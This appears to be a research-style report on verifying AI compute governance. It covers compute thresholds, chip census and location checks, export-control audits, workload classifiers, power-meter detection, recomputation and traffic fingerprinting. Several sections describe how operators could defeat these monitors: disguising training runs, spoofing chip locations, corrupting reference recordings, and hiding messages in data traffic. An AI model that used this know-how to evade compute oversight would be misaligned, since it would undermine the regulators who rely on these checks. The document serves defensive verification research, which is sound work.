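Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, typically adds less than 1% to the compute used in pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). One stage of fine-tuning for a model called Tülu 405B used about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, or one part in 80,000 of what the original training took. The model's average test score rose only from 58.2 to 61.2, but such training can improve particular skills much more.

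*Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing threshold regime counts training compute and that none imposes a duty based on the compute used to run a finished model. A model can perform better if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and picks the best. *Beyond Training* suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that an ability that needs 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers at once may need only 10²⁴ in one that works this way. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including running compute in any measure of a model's potential. But a developer can't know before release how much compute users will use, so a regulator would have to choose an amount to assume.

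### Legal thresholds and their critics

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can contest this, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. A lower threshold helps decide which models count as general-purpose. The Slaughter and May note *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports that the Commission raised this lower threshold from 10²² to 10²³ after consultation, and that the Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for capabilities.

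President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to the federal government. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but California and New York have since written the same threshold into state law.

Critics doubt that any fixed compute threshold will stay useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. For example, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. OpenAI seems to have focused on reinforcement learning on a smaller model instead of a larger pretraining run. A threshold between the two amounts would have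 covered GPT-4.5 but exempted GPT-5, the more capable model.

Erben and colleagues had similarly warned that if developers kept reusing the same base model and improving it with further training that used little compute, compute would stop predicting ability and thresholds would no longer work as an early warning. Their project ended in June 2025, and they saw no sign of this. GPT-5 is a partial sign, but one pair of models does not prove that compute has stopped predicting ability, and Epoch expected OpenAI's next generation to use more compute again.

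The strongest defence of thresholds is that they only need to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. Erben and colleagues would use them to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ so that regulators are not overwhelmed. Their projections for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models above 10²⁵. The compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, growth in compute would offset a tenfold increase in the threshold in about a year and a half.

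As training methods improve, a regulator who wants to catch a particular dangerous ability has to keep lowering the compute threshold. A regulator with a small staff who wants to study the newest models has to keep raising it. Compute thresholds suit the second aim much better, but someone must still test the models they select, which brings the difficulties evaluators already face.

A treaty that banned training above some amount of compute would rely much more heavily on the compute figure. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements. Four set a limit on training compute, with ceilings from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold range. One of the four would monitor any group of more than 16 H100 chips, and 16 fit in two servers.

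### Counting the world's chips

To enforce a ceiling, inspectors would have to know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, which has tried to count advanced AI chips from public sources such as company documents, building permits and satellite images. Of about 20.2 million chips, Epoch traced 15.7 million (78%) to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming owners, and 3.36 million to a mix of small known companies and unknown ones. It has identified the buildings that house about 3 million chips, only 15% of the total.

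Epoch looked only for large facilities, so governments with legal powers could do better. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

That limit is far too loose for a treaty. If the missing chips were as fast as H100s and ran at 35% utilisation, 100,000 of them would complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 33 days. A census would have to account for more than 99.5% of the world's chips to rule that out by counting alone. UN inspectors had a much easier task detecting Iraq's missing growth media, because almost half of the supply was unaccounted for.

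The alternative is to search for the buildings. The table shows how that gets harder with size. The training times assume H100 chips running at 35% utilisation.

| Chips | Power | Visible signs | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁵ | Time for 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | 8 hours | 3 days | 33 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water chillers | 3 days | 33 days | 11 months |
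| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | 33 days | 11 months | 9 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a shipping container | 11 months | 9 years | 90 years |

Satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts (MW). At that size the chips need only about 2,000 square metres of floor but produce so much heat that the building usually has cooling towers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of them stands out. In one test, software that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below that size.

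Electricity records are of limited use for finding hidden data centres because smelters, paper mills, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily day and night. The United States has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites, some of which use up to 500 MW. A 1 MW hidden data centre uses about as much power as a large hospital.

These figures suggest that today's tools could support a ceiling of 10²⁶ much better than one of 10²⁴. Someone cheating at a site too small for satellites to recognise would need at least about 11 months to reach 10²⁶, but could reach 10²⁴ in days.

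### Why hidden chips are the weak point

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI treaty into three tasks. Inspectors have to stop monitored chips from doing forbidden work, make sure every new chip goes to a monitored site, and find existing chips that a government has hidden.

They think monitored chips can be controlled, even if a violation takes few of them. Inspectors know where these chips are and can have the power cut if they cannot tell what the chips are doing. Engineers are now testing devices to solve that problem. New chips are also manageable, because governments could track each one from the factory or, in the worst case, halt production at the few plants that exist. Smuggling gets easier as the number of chips needed for a violation falls, but tracking does not stop working at any particular number.

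Finding hidden chips does have such a point. As sites shrink, they give off weaker signals and resemble many more ordinary buildings. The world has between 335 and 1,325 known data centres above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. In the earlier example, where better methods cut the chips needed from 10,000 to about 120 in four years, inspectors would end up looking for ordinary air conditioning instead of cooling towers.

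A government can keep a larger site from being detected if it generates its own power, builds underground or disguises the cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency had the same problem in Iraq, where its inspections of declared sites missed a secret nuclear weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War.

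The proposals Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed concentrate on monitoring known chips and give less attention to hidden ones. They do not conclude that researchers should switch to detecting hidden chips, since progress there may be harder. The 10 MW figure rests on one open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the analysis could also be too optimistic, since it assumes that the controls on declared and new chips work, and leaves out consumer graphics cards, legal barriers and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

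Distributed training, in which several data centres train the same model over long-distance connections, would make small sites more dangerous. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run, and therefore recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. *The Closing Window* (2026) says that if the technique improves enough, governments could cap the memory or the size of unmonitored clusters, ask internet companies to look for suspicious traffic, or leave the search to intelligence agencies. But a lower size cap would bring many more sites under inspection, and a skilled cheat could disguise the traffic.

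### Checking where a chip is

If inspectors begin with a good list of chips, they can try to keep it accurate by checking where each chip is. One method uses the time a signal takes to travel. Advanced AI chips contain a secret digital key that identifies them. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its key, and the server measures the delay.

No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. A reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, or about 1,000 if the signal went through ordinary optical fibre, in which light is slower. A slow reply does not prove that the chip is far away, because a poor connection can also cause the delay.

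*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ways to cheat location checks that rely on network delay. An owner can lengthen the delay to obscure where a chip is. If inspectors assume ordinary internet speeds, an owner with a fast private cable can make a distant chip seem closer. Inspectors can defend against this by assuming the speed of light, but each server's measurement then leaves a larger area where the chip could be, so they need more servers near the countries of concern. Someone who took over a server could falsify the measurements, and a thief who extracted a chip's key could make another device answer in its place.

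The method also cannot locate chips in transit or in a warehouse, because a chip has to be running and connected to reply. A register of where each chip belongs would partly solve this, since a chip that never came online would attract attention.

Checking the location of chips would cost little. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. Engineers have tested a basic version on H100 chips, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing the technology. In March 2026 a House of Representatives committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips. A usable tool is close, and the main thing missing is a law requiring companies to use it.

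### Lessons from export controls

The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips, so it has an immediate reason to check where they go. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces the rules. Avellar and Grunewald assess ten kinds of check that BIS could introduce within about a year. The table shows seven of them, with the researchers' effectiveness ratings.

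| Check | How it works | Effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping records | An auditor traces a sample of chips through invoices and transport documents | Low | Forged papers |
| Site inspection | Inspectors count chips and read serial numbers | High | Cost, and fake equipment |
| Live video tour | Staff film whatever the auditor asks to see | Medium | Computer-generated video |
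| Random returns | The owner must quickly send in chips that BIS names | High | Needs a register of owners |
| Signal delay | Servers time the chip's replies | High | Works only on running chips |
| Customer checks | The seller searches company records for hidden owners | Medium | Works only before the sale |
| Cloud audits | An auditor checks how much computing power cloud companies gave each customer | Medium | Export rules do not yet cover cloud access |

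A criminal case shows how a buyer can fool a site inspection. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, a server maker, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working copies of servers, with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for equipment already sent to China. One of the accused allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors confirm the identity of the people they meet and check that the machines run.

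Random returns would be harder to fake. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to the nearest American embassy or consulate, too little time to bring diverted chips back from another country unnoticed. If a company had diverted 10% of its chips and BIS asked for 30, the chance that at least one was missing would be 96%. If it had diverted only 1%, the chance would be 26%. Like the random searches of British bunkers, this method is suited to finding large violations. It would add little to owners' work, because data centres already replace faulty chips. One American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of its advanced chips each year.

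BIS has a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency for the 2027 financial year, which Avellar and Grunewald say would not close the gap. They suggest that BIS accredit private auditors, but no accreditation scheme exists yet. Congress could therefore fund some of the missing capacity without any new invention.

Even perfect location checks would not show who is using a chip. A Chinese company could rent time on chips in Malaysia that never leave their registered address, and this might be legal because export rules do not cover cloud access. Cloud companies could check customers' identities, but Congress or BIS would first have to extend the rules to them.

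Avellar and Grunewald hope that export controls will be a trial for the checks an AI treaty would need. The methods would carry over better than the leverage. The US government can block further chip sales to a buyer that ignores a return request, but that threat wouldn't work on a Chinese company that uses chips made in China. A treaty would therefore depend on the Chinese government agreeing to register the country's chip production and let foreigners check the register.

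## Laboratory tests of devices that check what chips are doing

Even a complete register of chips would not show what they were computing. If a treaty capped training but let data centres run finished models for customers, inspectors would have to tell the two apart without seeing the models or the customers' data. Workload classification means inferring a chip's activity from physical or software signals.

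Observers can infer from a chip's power draw that it is training a model because the stages of training draw different amounts of power. The chip runs the model, works out how to change the weights, and then updates them.

### The chip's own sensors

Nvidia chips already report their power draw, temperature, clock speeds and memory use. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine such readings once a second. They cut the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated features of each window, such as its average power and how regularly the power rose and fell. They trained a random forest of 400 decision trees, which vote on whether a window shows training.

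The recordings cover 1,404 runs and about 117 chip-hours on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to servers with eight data-centre chips. Some runs trained models, others used already trained models, and the rest did unrelated work such as cryptocurrency mining. The classifier labelled 98.2% of the windows correctly. It detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of other work. When trained on recordings from eight GPU models, it was over 99% accurate on undisguised work on the ninth. A classifier trained on recordings from a single consumer card often did worse than chance on data-centre chips, so inspectors would need examples from many kinds of hardware.

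Rahman and Tajdari then tried to defeat their own classifier. Over five rounds they devised 20 families of disguise, retraining the classifier after each round. To imitate an unforeseen disguise, they left one family out of the training examples and tested the classifier on it. On average, the classifier detected 95.2% of disguises designed without access to it, and between 43% and 87% of those designed by someone who had studied an earlier version. The earlier version had caught as few as 6% of the second group. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several chips, which is encouraging because training a large model takes many chips.

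The weak results matter for a treaty because inspectors probably could not keep their classifier secret. A government will want to examine a monitoring device before allowing it into its data centres, as the hosts of nuclear and chemical inspections did.

The readings also pass through software that the operator controls, so the operator could falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari's results hold only if the chip protects its sensors from tampering, signs the data it sends and refuses to run altered monitoring software.

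### A probe on the power cable

A probe outside the chip doesn't rely on the chip's own reports. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200, an Nvidia data-centre chip, and sampled the magnetic field created by the current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight models, both in training and in use, and of 25 kinds of non-AI work.

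One random forest classified recordings as showing AI work or not, and a second classified the AI work as training or not. Together they were 97% accurate on models that were not in their training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power during the update stage. Accuracy hardly changed when the researchers kept only one sample in 256, so a much slower and cheaper instrument might be enough.

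Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings of training under four kinds of disguise. As in the sensor study, they tested each kind on a classifier that had learned only from the others. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of them, but only between 48% and 88% under the fourth, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checks for the update raised this to at least 98%. However, they designed the rule to fix that weakness, so the higher figure is weak evidence of how well the method would work on disguises they have not tried. Disguise slowed training by 28% to 69% compared with ordinary training of the same model.

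The probe's main drawback is that every monitored chip would need one, and the inspectorate would need physical access to the building, probably with permanent staff.

### Recordings of permitted work

Both classifiers learned from examples of training, and a classifier may fail on work that differs from its examples. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier using new recordings in their style. It detected only 0.6% of the windows in one run of hidden training. It also misclassified as training every window in which a model was reading users' prompts, which is permitted work.

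The alternative is to learn only what permitted work looks like and treat anything else as suspicious. Kimpson tested this signature check on one H200, using a probe on the power supply:

1. Inspectors watch the operator run each kind of declared work and record the current.
2. They fit a statistical model to these recordings. It scores later five-second windows by how much they differ from the declared work.
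3. They use a second set of recordings to set a threshold that only 5% of permitted windows exceed.
4. They monitor the chip and raise an alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 scored episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, among periods when the chip was answering prompts. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one alarm during 8.8 hours of declared work.

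Those 8.8 hours are weaker evidence than they seem, because the chip was idle for about 8.35 of them, including when the single alarm came. The monitor covered less than half an hour of permitted model use. It raised no alarms in that time, but the period is too short to rule out a rate of 6.3 false alarms an hour. The hidden run most like permitted work also scored only slightly above the threshold.

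An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. Harmless non-AI work kept the monitor in alarm almost continuously. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to an investigation but does not prove a breach.

The method depends on the reference recordings, so Kimpson deliberately corrupted them. When the reference left out idle time entirely, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, so inspectors would know that something was wrong. Other failures would give them no warning. When idle time was missing from the first set of recordings but present in the second, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on permitted work. Training hidden in the second set had a similar effect. When it made up about 5% of those recordings, detection of one hidden run fell to zero.

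Inspectors can check for silent failure by running known training on the chip and seeing whether the alarm sounds. A monitor that missed every episode flagged only 0.17% of this known training, so the check would expose it. But the check did not reveal the damage done by a small amount of training in the second set, because ordinary training still set off the alarm and only the less obvious hidden run escaped. The known training therefore has to resemble what a cheat would do, which inspectors may not know. Kimpson compares the problem to nuclear warhead verification, where inspectors who match weapons against a template must first establish that the template is genuine.

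### False alarms across a whole data centre

At one alarm per 8.8 chip-hours, a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 alarms an hour. This is a naive extrapolation from a single alarm. If alarms occur independently at a constant rate, that one alarm is consistent with a site-wide rate of about 290 to 63,000 an hour.

The classifier that uses the chip's own sensors has a similar problem. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 chips are secretly being used for training. At Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, a single 30-second check would flag about 990 of them, along with about 3,000 of the others, so about three-quarters of the flags would be false alarms.

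If inspectors monitoring 100,000 chips could investigate ten alarms a day, each chip could raise a false alarm only once in 240,000 hours, or about 27 years. Under the 3/n rule used earlier for clean trials, testers would need about 720,000 chip-hours of permitted work without one alarm to demonstrate this, or 1,000 chips running for 30 days. If chips rent for $3 an hour, the test would cost about $2.2 million. A government could pay for that now, though the monitor might well fail the test.

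Inspectors could assess alarms together rather than one by one, since a large forbidden run would involve many chips at once. At 11,000 false alarms an hour, there would be about 190 in a typical minute and rarely more than 230. A hidden run that set off alarms on 1,000 chips in the same minute would stand out.

This reasoning fails if false alarms also arrive together. A software update or a new product could change the power signal on thousands of chips doing permitted work in the same minute. Kimpson's data suggest this danger is real. In a side experiment, a reference made from a few minutes of one day's work flagged 29% of the same kind of permitted work on other days. Kimpson therefore recommends recording references over several sessions. An operator that serves many models would have to do this for each one, and Kimpson did not test how the effort grows with the number of models.

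### One meter for a whole building

One meter on a data centre's main power supply would replace thousands of detectors. In large training runs, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results, about once a second, and the building's power draw rises and falls at the same rate. When a data centre answers users' prompts, the requests arrive and finish at different times, so the power draw fluctuates irregularly.

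Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, look for this beat. Its tempo drifts as chips heat up or network links slow down, so tests for a fixed frequency fail. Their method, borrowed from sonar and gravitational-wave research, divides the recording into short frames and finds the strongest tempo that changes only gradually between them. If this tempo stands out enough from the background, the method classifies the recording as training.

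All the recordings were simulated. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method caught at least 96% of it in five-minute observations, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It needs only a modest meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second.

The tests also covered eight kinds of disguise and assumed that the operator knew exactly how the detector worked. Only one kind often defeated the detector, and its most effective version hid 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the detector still caught 87% of runs disguised this way, but most of the rest would have escaped however long inspectors watched. In a small experiment on a real chip, the operator needed 93% more computation to train an equally good model under this disguise. That model had 30 million parameters, and the extra computation needed for a model thousands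 of times larger is unknown.

For the day-long test, the researchers set the false-alarm rate at 0.1%, and 3 of 2,000 simulated honest days triggered an alarm. At these rates, a thousand data centres would produce one or two false alarms a day, compared with thousands an hour from individual chips. If real buildings behaved like the simulated ones, an 87% detection rate would exceed the 67% that deterred the middle temptation in the earlier worked example.

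Real buildings may behave differently from the simulation. The simulated pattern of training comes from published measurements, but the researchers designed the pattern for answering prompts themselves and have not checked it against real recordings. The method detects a regular rhythm, which legitimate work can also produce, for instance when a data centre processes a large batch of documents. Inspectors could list each site's known rhythms, but an operator might learn the list and exploit it.

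### How much work a power meter can miss

A treaty might permit small training runs and ban large ones, but a regular beat does not reveal how much computation took place. Every operation uses energy, so the same three researchers tested total energy use as a measure. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that energy use alone sets only a loose limit on hidden work.

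The energy an operation uses varies with the data, the precision of the numbers and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Suppose an operator declares 100 units of work that could each use between 1.0 and 1.4 joules. Inspectors must then accept any total up to 140 joules. If the declared work actually used 100 joules, the operator could use the other 40 for hidden operations. At 0.5 joules per unit, that would allow 80 units of undeclared work. If the inspectors knew that the declared work used between 1.00 and 1.02 joules per unit, the operator could hide at most 4 units. The full calculation also allows for uncertainty about cooling and other overheads, and for the time the chip has left for undeclared work.

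The researchers measured these ranges on A100 chips, an older Nvidia model. In the worst case, hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity at the declared precision could have gone undetected by the meter. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work at lower precision runs faster. An operator may not be able to reach this mathematical upper limit, but the researchers found a real schedule that hid at least 0.41 times that capacity. Under the strictest restrictions on the operator, including the right to re-run the declared work, the limit fell to 0.059.

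In the earlier example, 50,000 chips running at full speed for 90 days could perform 3.9 × 10²⁶ operations. If these fractions applied there, an operator could hide 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations at 0.41, enough to break a cap of 10²⁶, but only 2.3 × 10²⁵ at 0.059. Power readings would then support such a cap only if inspectors could also re-run declared work.

### Re-running the work

Recomputation means re-running a sample of declared work to check that it gives the declared result. Inspectors might run the declared model on a logged prompt and compare its answer with the logged one. This comparison is difficult because chips often give different answers to the same prompt, even when the work was declared accurately.

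The same model can give different answers to the same prompt because chips round numbers, which makes the order of addition matter. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests it handles together. The resulting differences are tiny, but they sometimes change a word, which then affects every later word. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 attempts, even with no deliberate randomness. Someone who is cheating could therefore attribute any mismatch found in a check to rounding.

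DiFR separates ordinary rounding noise from real changes. To choose each token, a model gives every possible token a score, and the software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers are all determined by a starting value called a seed. Inspectors who know the seed can reproduce them, so an honest operator's results should differ from theirs only because of rounding. The inspectors feed the whole answer through a trusted copy of the model and check whether the operator's token has the highest total at each step. If it doesn't, they record how far its total falls below the highest. A high average gap over many tokens indicates that the operator did not run the model as declared.

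Karvonen and colleagues designed DiFR mainly for customers who want to check that a cloud company is running the model it advertises. With a shared seed, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method could identify an operator who had reduced the precision of a model's weights to 4 bits, a common way to save money, almost perfectly within 300 tokens. A subtler shortcut typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When the researchers pooled results from different types of chip, the results from honest operators varied more, and for one model the method could no longer detect the smallest changes.

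A second version compares compressed summaries of the model's internal activity and can detect the 4-bit change within two tokens. But the operator has to store extra data and could compute matching summaries for text that the model never wrote.

DiFR still tolerates some noise, which leaves a cheat some room to hide messages or extra work. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that inspectors need not tolerate any. When he repeated runs under identical conditions, the results matched to the last bit. The operator has to record five things:

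- the type of chip
- the exact weights
- how it divided the model among chips
- the software versions
- how many requests the chip processed together at each step

Only the last of these usually changes during operation, and recording it takes one number per step. The exception was software that adds numbers in whatever order they arrive, which Cankaya found in some ways of handling heavily compressed models.

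Inspectors could check calculations without using the same type of chip. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates how GPUs round numbers. It reproduced calculations that four types of Nvidia chip had made while running a model with 4 billion parameters. In one of the model's main components, all 71 million intermediate values matched.

The program is slow, but inspectors need to check only a sample of records. If an operator misreports one record in 1,000, checking 3,200 random records gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many the operator holds. Cankaya estimates that checking that many would take tens to hundreds of processors. Rarer cheating requires a larger sample, because the same check would have a 27% chance of finding a false record if only one in 10,000 were false.

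Cankaya tested only Nvidia chips, and only for running models, whereas most proposed caps apply to training. Training software is more likely to add numbers in an unpredictable order, although alternatives exist. Even with perfect precision, a matching result from recomputation would prove that the declared work took place, but not that the chip did nothing else.

### Fingerprinting the traffic

Records of everything that enters and leaves a data centre could narrow that gap, because hidden work is of little use until someone takes the results out. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues designed a gateway to make such records, but they have not built it.

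The gateway would sit on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. For each piece of traffic, it would compute a hash, a short code that changes completely if the data changes at all, and send only the hash to the inspectors. They would later pick hashes at random, and the operator would have to send the matching data to a separate facility that both sides trust. There, inspectors could check that the data matched the hash, and re-run the computation, without seeing the data themselves. Because the inspectors would already have the hashes, the operator could not rewrite its records afterwards.

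Each side also has to trust the gateway. The inspectors fear that the operator will hide messages in the traffic, and the operator fears that the inspectors will extract secrets. The gateway would alter the timing of traffic and overwrite unused fields, which could carry hidden messages. An optical splitter on the inspectors' cable would give the operator a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so it could confirm that only hashes leave. The researchers say this removes the need for any processor that both sides must trust. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers.

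The gateway would make it harder to take out the results of a forbidden computation, but would not stop the computation itself. It also would not stop someone from carrying a hard drive through the door or sending data over an unrecorded cable, so guards or sensors would have to cover the whole building.

### Conditions the tests left out

The experiments are small compared with the data centres where the devices are meant to be used. Most also tested detectors only against disguises fixed in advance, whereas a government trying to cheat would study the detector and adapt.

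| Method | Tested on | Opposition | What inspectors have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip's own sensors | Nine GPU models, up to eight chips at a time | Five rounds of new disguises | The chip's sensors and monitoring software |
| Current probe | One chip, models of up to 21 billion parameters | Four fixed disguises | The probe |
| Signature check | One chip, one model of 168 million parameters | Five fixed disguises | The probe and the reference recordings |
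| Building power meter | Simulated recordings | Eight disguises by an operator who knew the detector | The meter and the assumed pattern of honest work |
| Energy limit | A100 chips | Calculated worst case | The meter, and evidence that the declared work ran |
| DiFR | Three models of 8 to 30 billion parameters | Wrong settings and one simple manipulation | The trusted copy of the model and the shared seed |
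| Bit-exact re-running | Emulation of one 4-billion-parameter model | None | The copy of the weights and the logged settings |
| Traffic fingerprints | Nothing built | None | Control of every route out of the building |

The researchers also acted as both inspector and inspected party in every experiment, as each country did in the early trial inspections of chemical plants. No one has yet tested any of these devices against a rival state with its own engineers, a large budget and months to prepare.

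## Studies of what could be verified, and the research field behind them

Since 2020, researchers have been publishing schemes for checking compliance with AI rules, which include the power monitors, network gateways and re-running methods that engineers are testing. Several of these schemes estimate which rules governments could verify today and which would have to wait for new equipment, so they help show whether the obstacle is missing tools or missing political will.

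### From principles to checkable claims

By 2020 many AI companies had published ethics principles, but outsiders could rarely tell whether a company followed its own. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) urged developers to make verifiable claims, meaning statements precise enough to be proved false, with evidence that outsiders can weigh. A promise to follow a published protocol for handling data could qualify, but a promise to act in society's interests is too vague. The 59 researchers who wrote the paper came from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google and Intel.

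Their ten recommendations fall under three headings. The institutional ones include outside audits, staged attacks on a developer's own systems, and the sharing of incidents. The software ones include audit trails and interpretability research. The hardware ones include security features in AI chips, precise measurement of computing power, and more computing power for academics to test companies' claims. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the UN's scientific advisers, uses similar headings and adds protection for whistleblowers. It notes that European, American and Chinese rules rely on developers' reports about themselves, and it does not consider these a substitute for outside checks.

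An appendix to the 2020 paper applies the idea to arms control. Brundage and colleagues thought that a ban was more likely to succeed when four conditions held:

- a clear line separates banned weapons from permitted ones
- people find the weapon more horrible than useful
- states can tell whether others are complying
- the agreement needs few members

Only the condition about compliance directly concerns verification tools, although research could also help to draw clearer lines. They already judged chips easier to govern than data or code, but could not yet say what checks on hardware would look like.

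### Shavit's scheme for monitoring training

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, offered the first detailed answer among these studies. (Chinchilla was a language model of 2022.) The scheme assumes an opponent who will cheat only if it can still appear honest, and it has three parts:

1. **In the chip.** The chip's firmware, its built-in control software, copies the model weights in its memory at random moments and records a hash of them. Because the moments are random, the owner cannot swap in false weights just beforehand.
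2. **In the data centre.** For every model, the developer keeps a training transcript, which consists of the data, the settings and some intermediate weights. When inspectors find a hash, the developer must supply the transcript that produced it.
3. **In the supply chain.** Governments track chips from the factory, so that inspectors know which chips exist and can examine a random sample.

The weights work as a fingerprint because two different training runs would almost never produce the same millions of numbers. Once inspectors have a genuine transcript, they can check more than the amount of computation. For example, they could enforce a rule about training data or test the finished model against a capability threshold. Cryptographic methods would have to keep the transcript secret.

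Inspectors also have to examine chips physically, since an owner with unlimited access can defeat a chip's protections. Most such attacks cause damage that an inspector could see. Owners who don't want inspectors in their facilities could instead send the chips selected for inspection to a neutral site.

Shavit's sampling formula gives the number of chips inspectors would need to examine. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ operations and the world has the 20.2 million chips that Epoch AI counted, each as fast as an H100. The formula aims to catch runs that reach twice the limit, using weights saved during the second half, because weights saved earlier don't prove that the run passed the limit.

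Completing that second half in 30 days would take about 38,600 chips at full speed. If each chip saves its weights every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of doing so at least once in those 30 days. A chip picked at random from the world's stock then has about a 0.18% chance of holding incriminating weights. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one such chip, inspectors would have to examine about 1,270 chips every 30 days, or 15,400 a year.

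| Limit on training (operations) | Chips to examine each year | Inspectors needed at 1,000 chips each |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 15,400 | 15 |
| 10²⁵ | 154,000 | 154 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.54 million | 1,540 |

Shavit estimated that a limit of 10²⁵ would require 232 inspectors, assuming ten million chips three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021, so a limit at or above 10²⁵ would require no more inspectors than the agency had. A limit of 10²⁴ would require more than five times as many.

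These numbers hold only if the register of chips is complete. A chip missing from the register can never be sampled, so hidden sites remain the weak point. Hundreds of thousands of chips sold by 2023 also lacked the security features the scheme needs.

The transcripts are also hard to check, because re-running a whole training run would cost as much as the original and might not reproduce it exactly. Shavit hoped that inspectors could re-run parts of the run and that faking a convincing transcript would be too hard, but left both as open problems. Cankaya later demonstrated exact re-running, but only for finished models answering prompts.

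Shavit also knew of no reliable way to tell training from other work, such as climate modelling, on the same chips. Until one existed, some chips would have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only those that the owner agreed to have monitored. The workload classifiers of 2026 are attempts to distinguish them reliably.

### Technical AI governance becomes a field

Reuel and colleagues named this field of work and organized its open problems into a grid. One axis lists capacities, the things people governing AI need to be able to do, and the other lists targets, the parts of the AI industry. Four of the six capacities apply separately to each of the four targets. The table gives one example for each combination.

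| Capacity | Data | Compute | Models and algorithms | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Finding harmful material in datasets | Classifying workloads | Making evaluations reliable | Measuring effects on society |
| Access | Letting outsiders study private datasets | Supplying computing power to researchers | Letting outsiders study models | Opening user logs to researchers |
| Verification | Proving what a model learned from | Checking a chip's location | Proving how a developer trained a model | Making audits checkable |
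| Security | Preventing extraction of training data | Making chips tamper-proof | Preventing theft of weights | Detecting attacks on a system in use |

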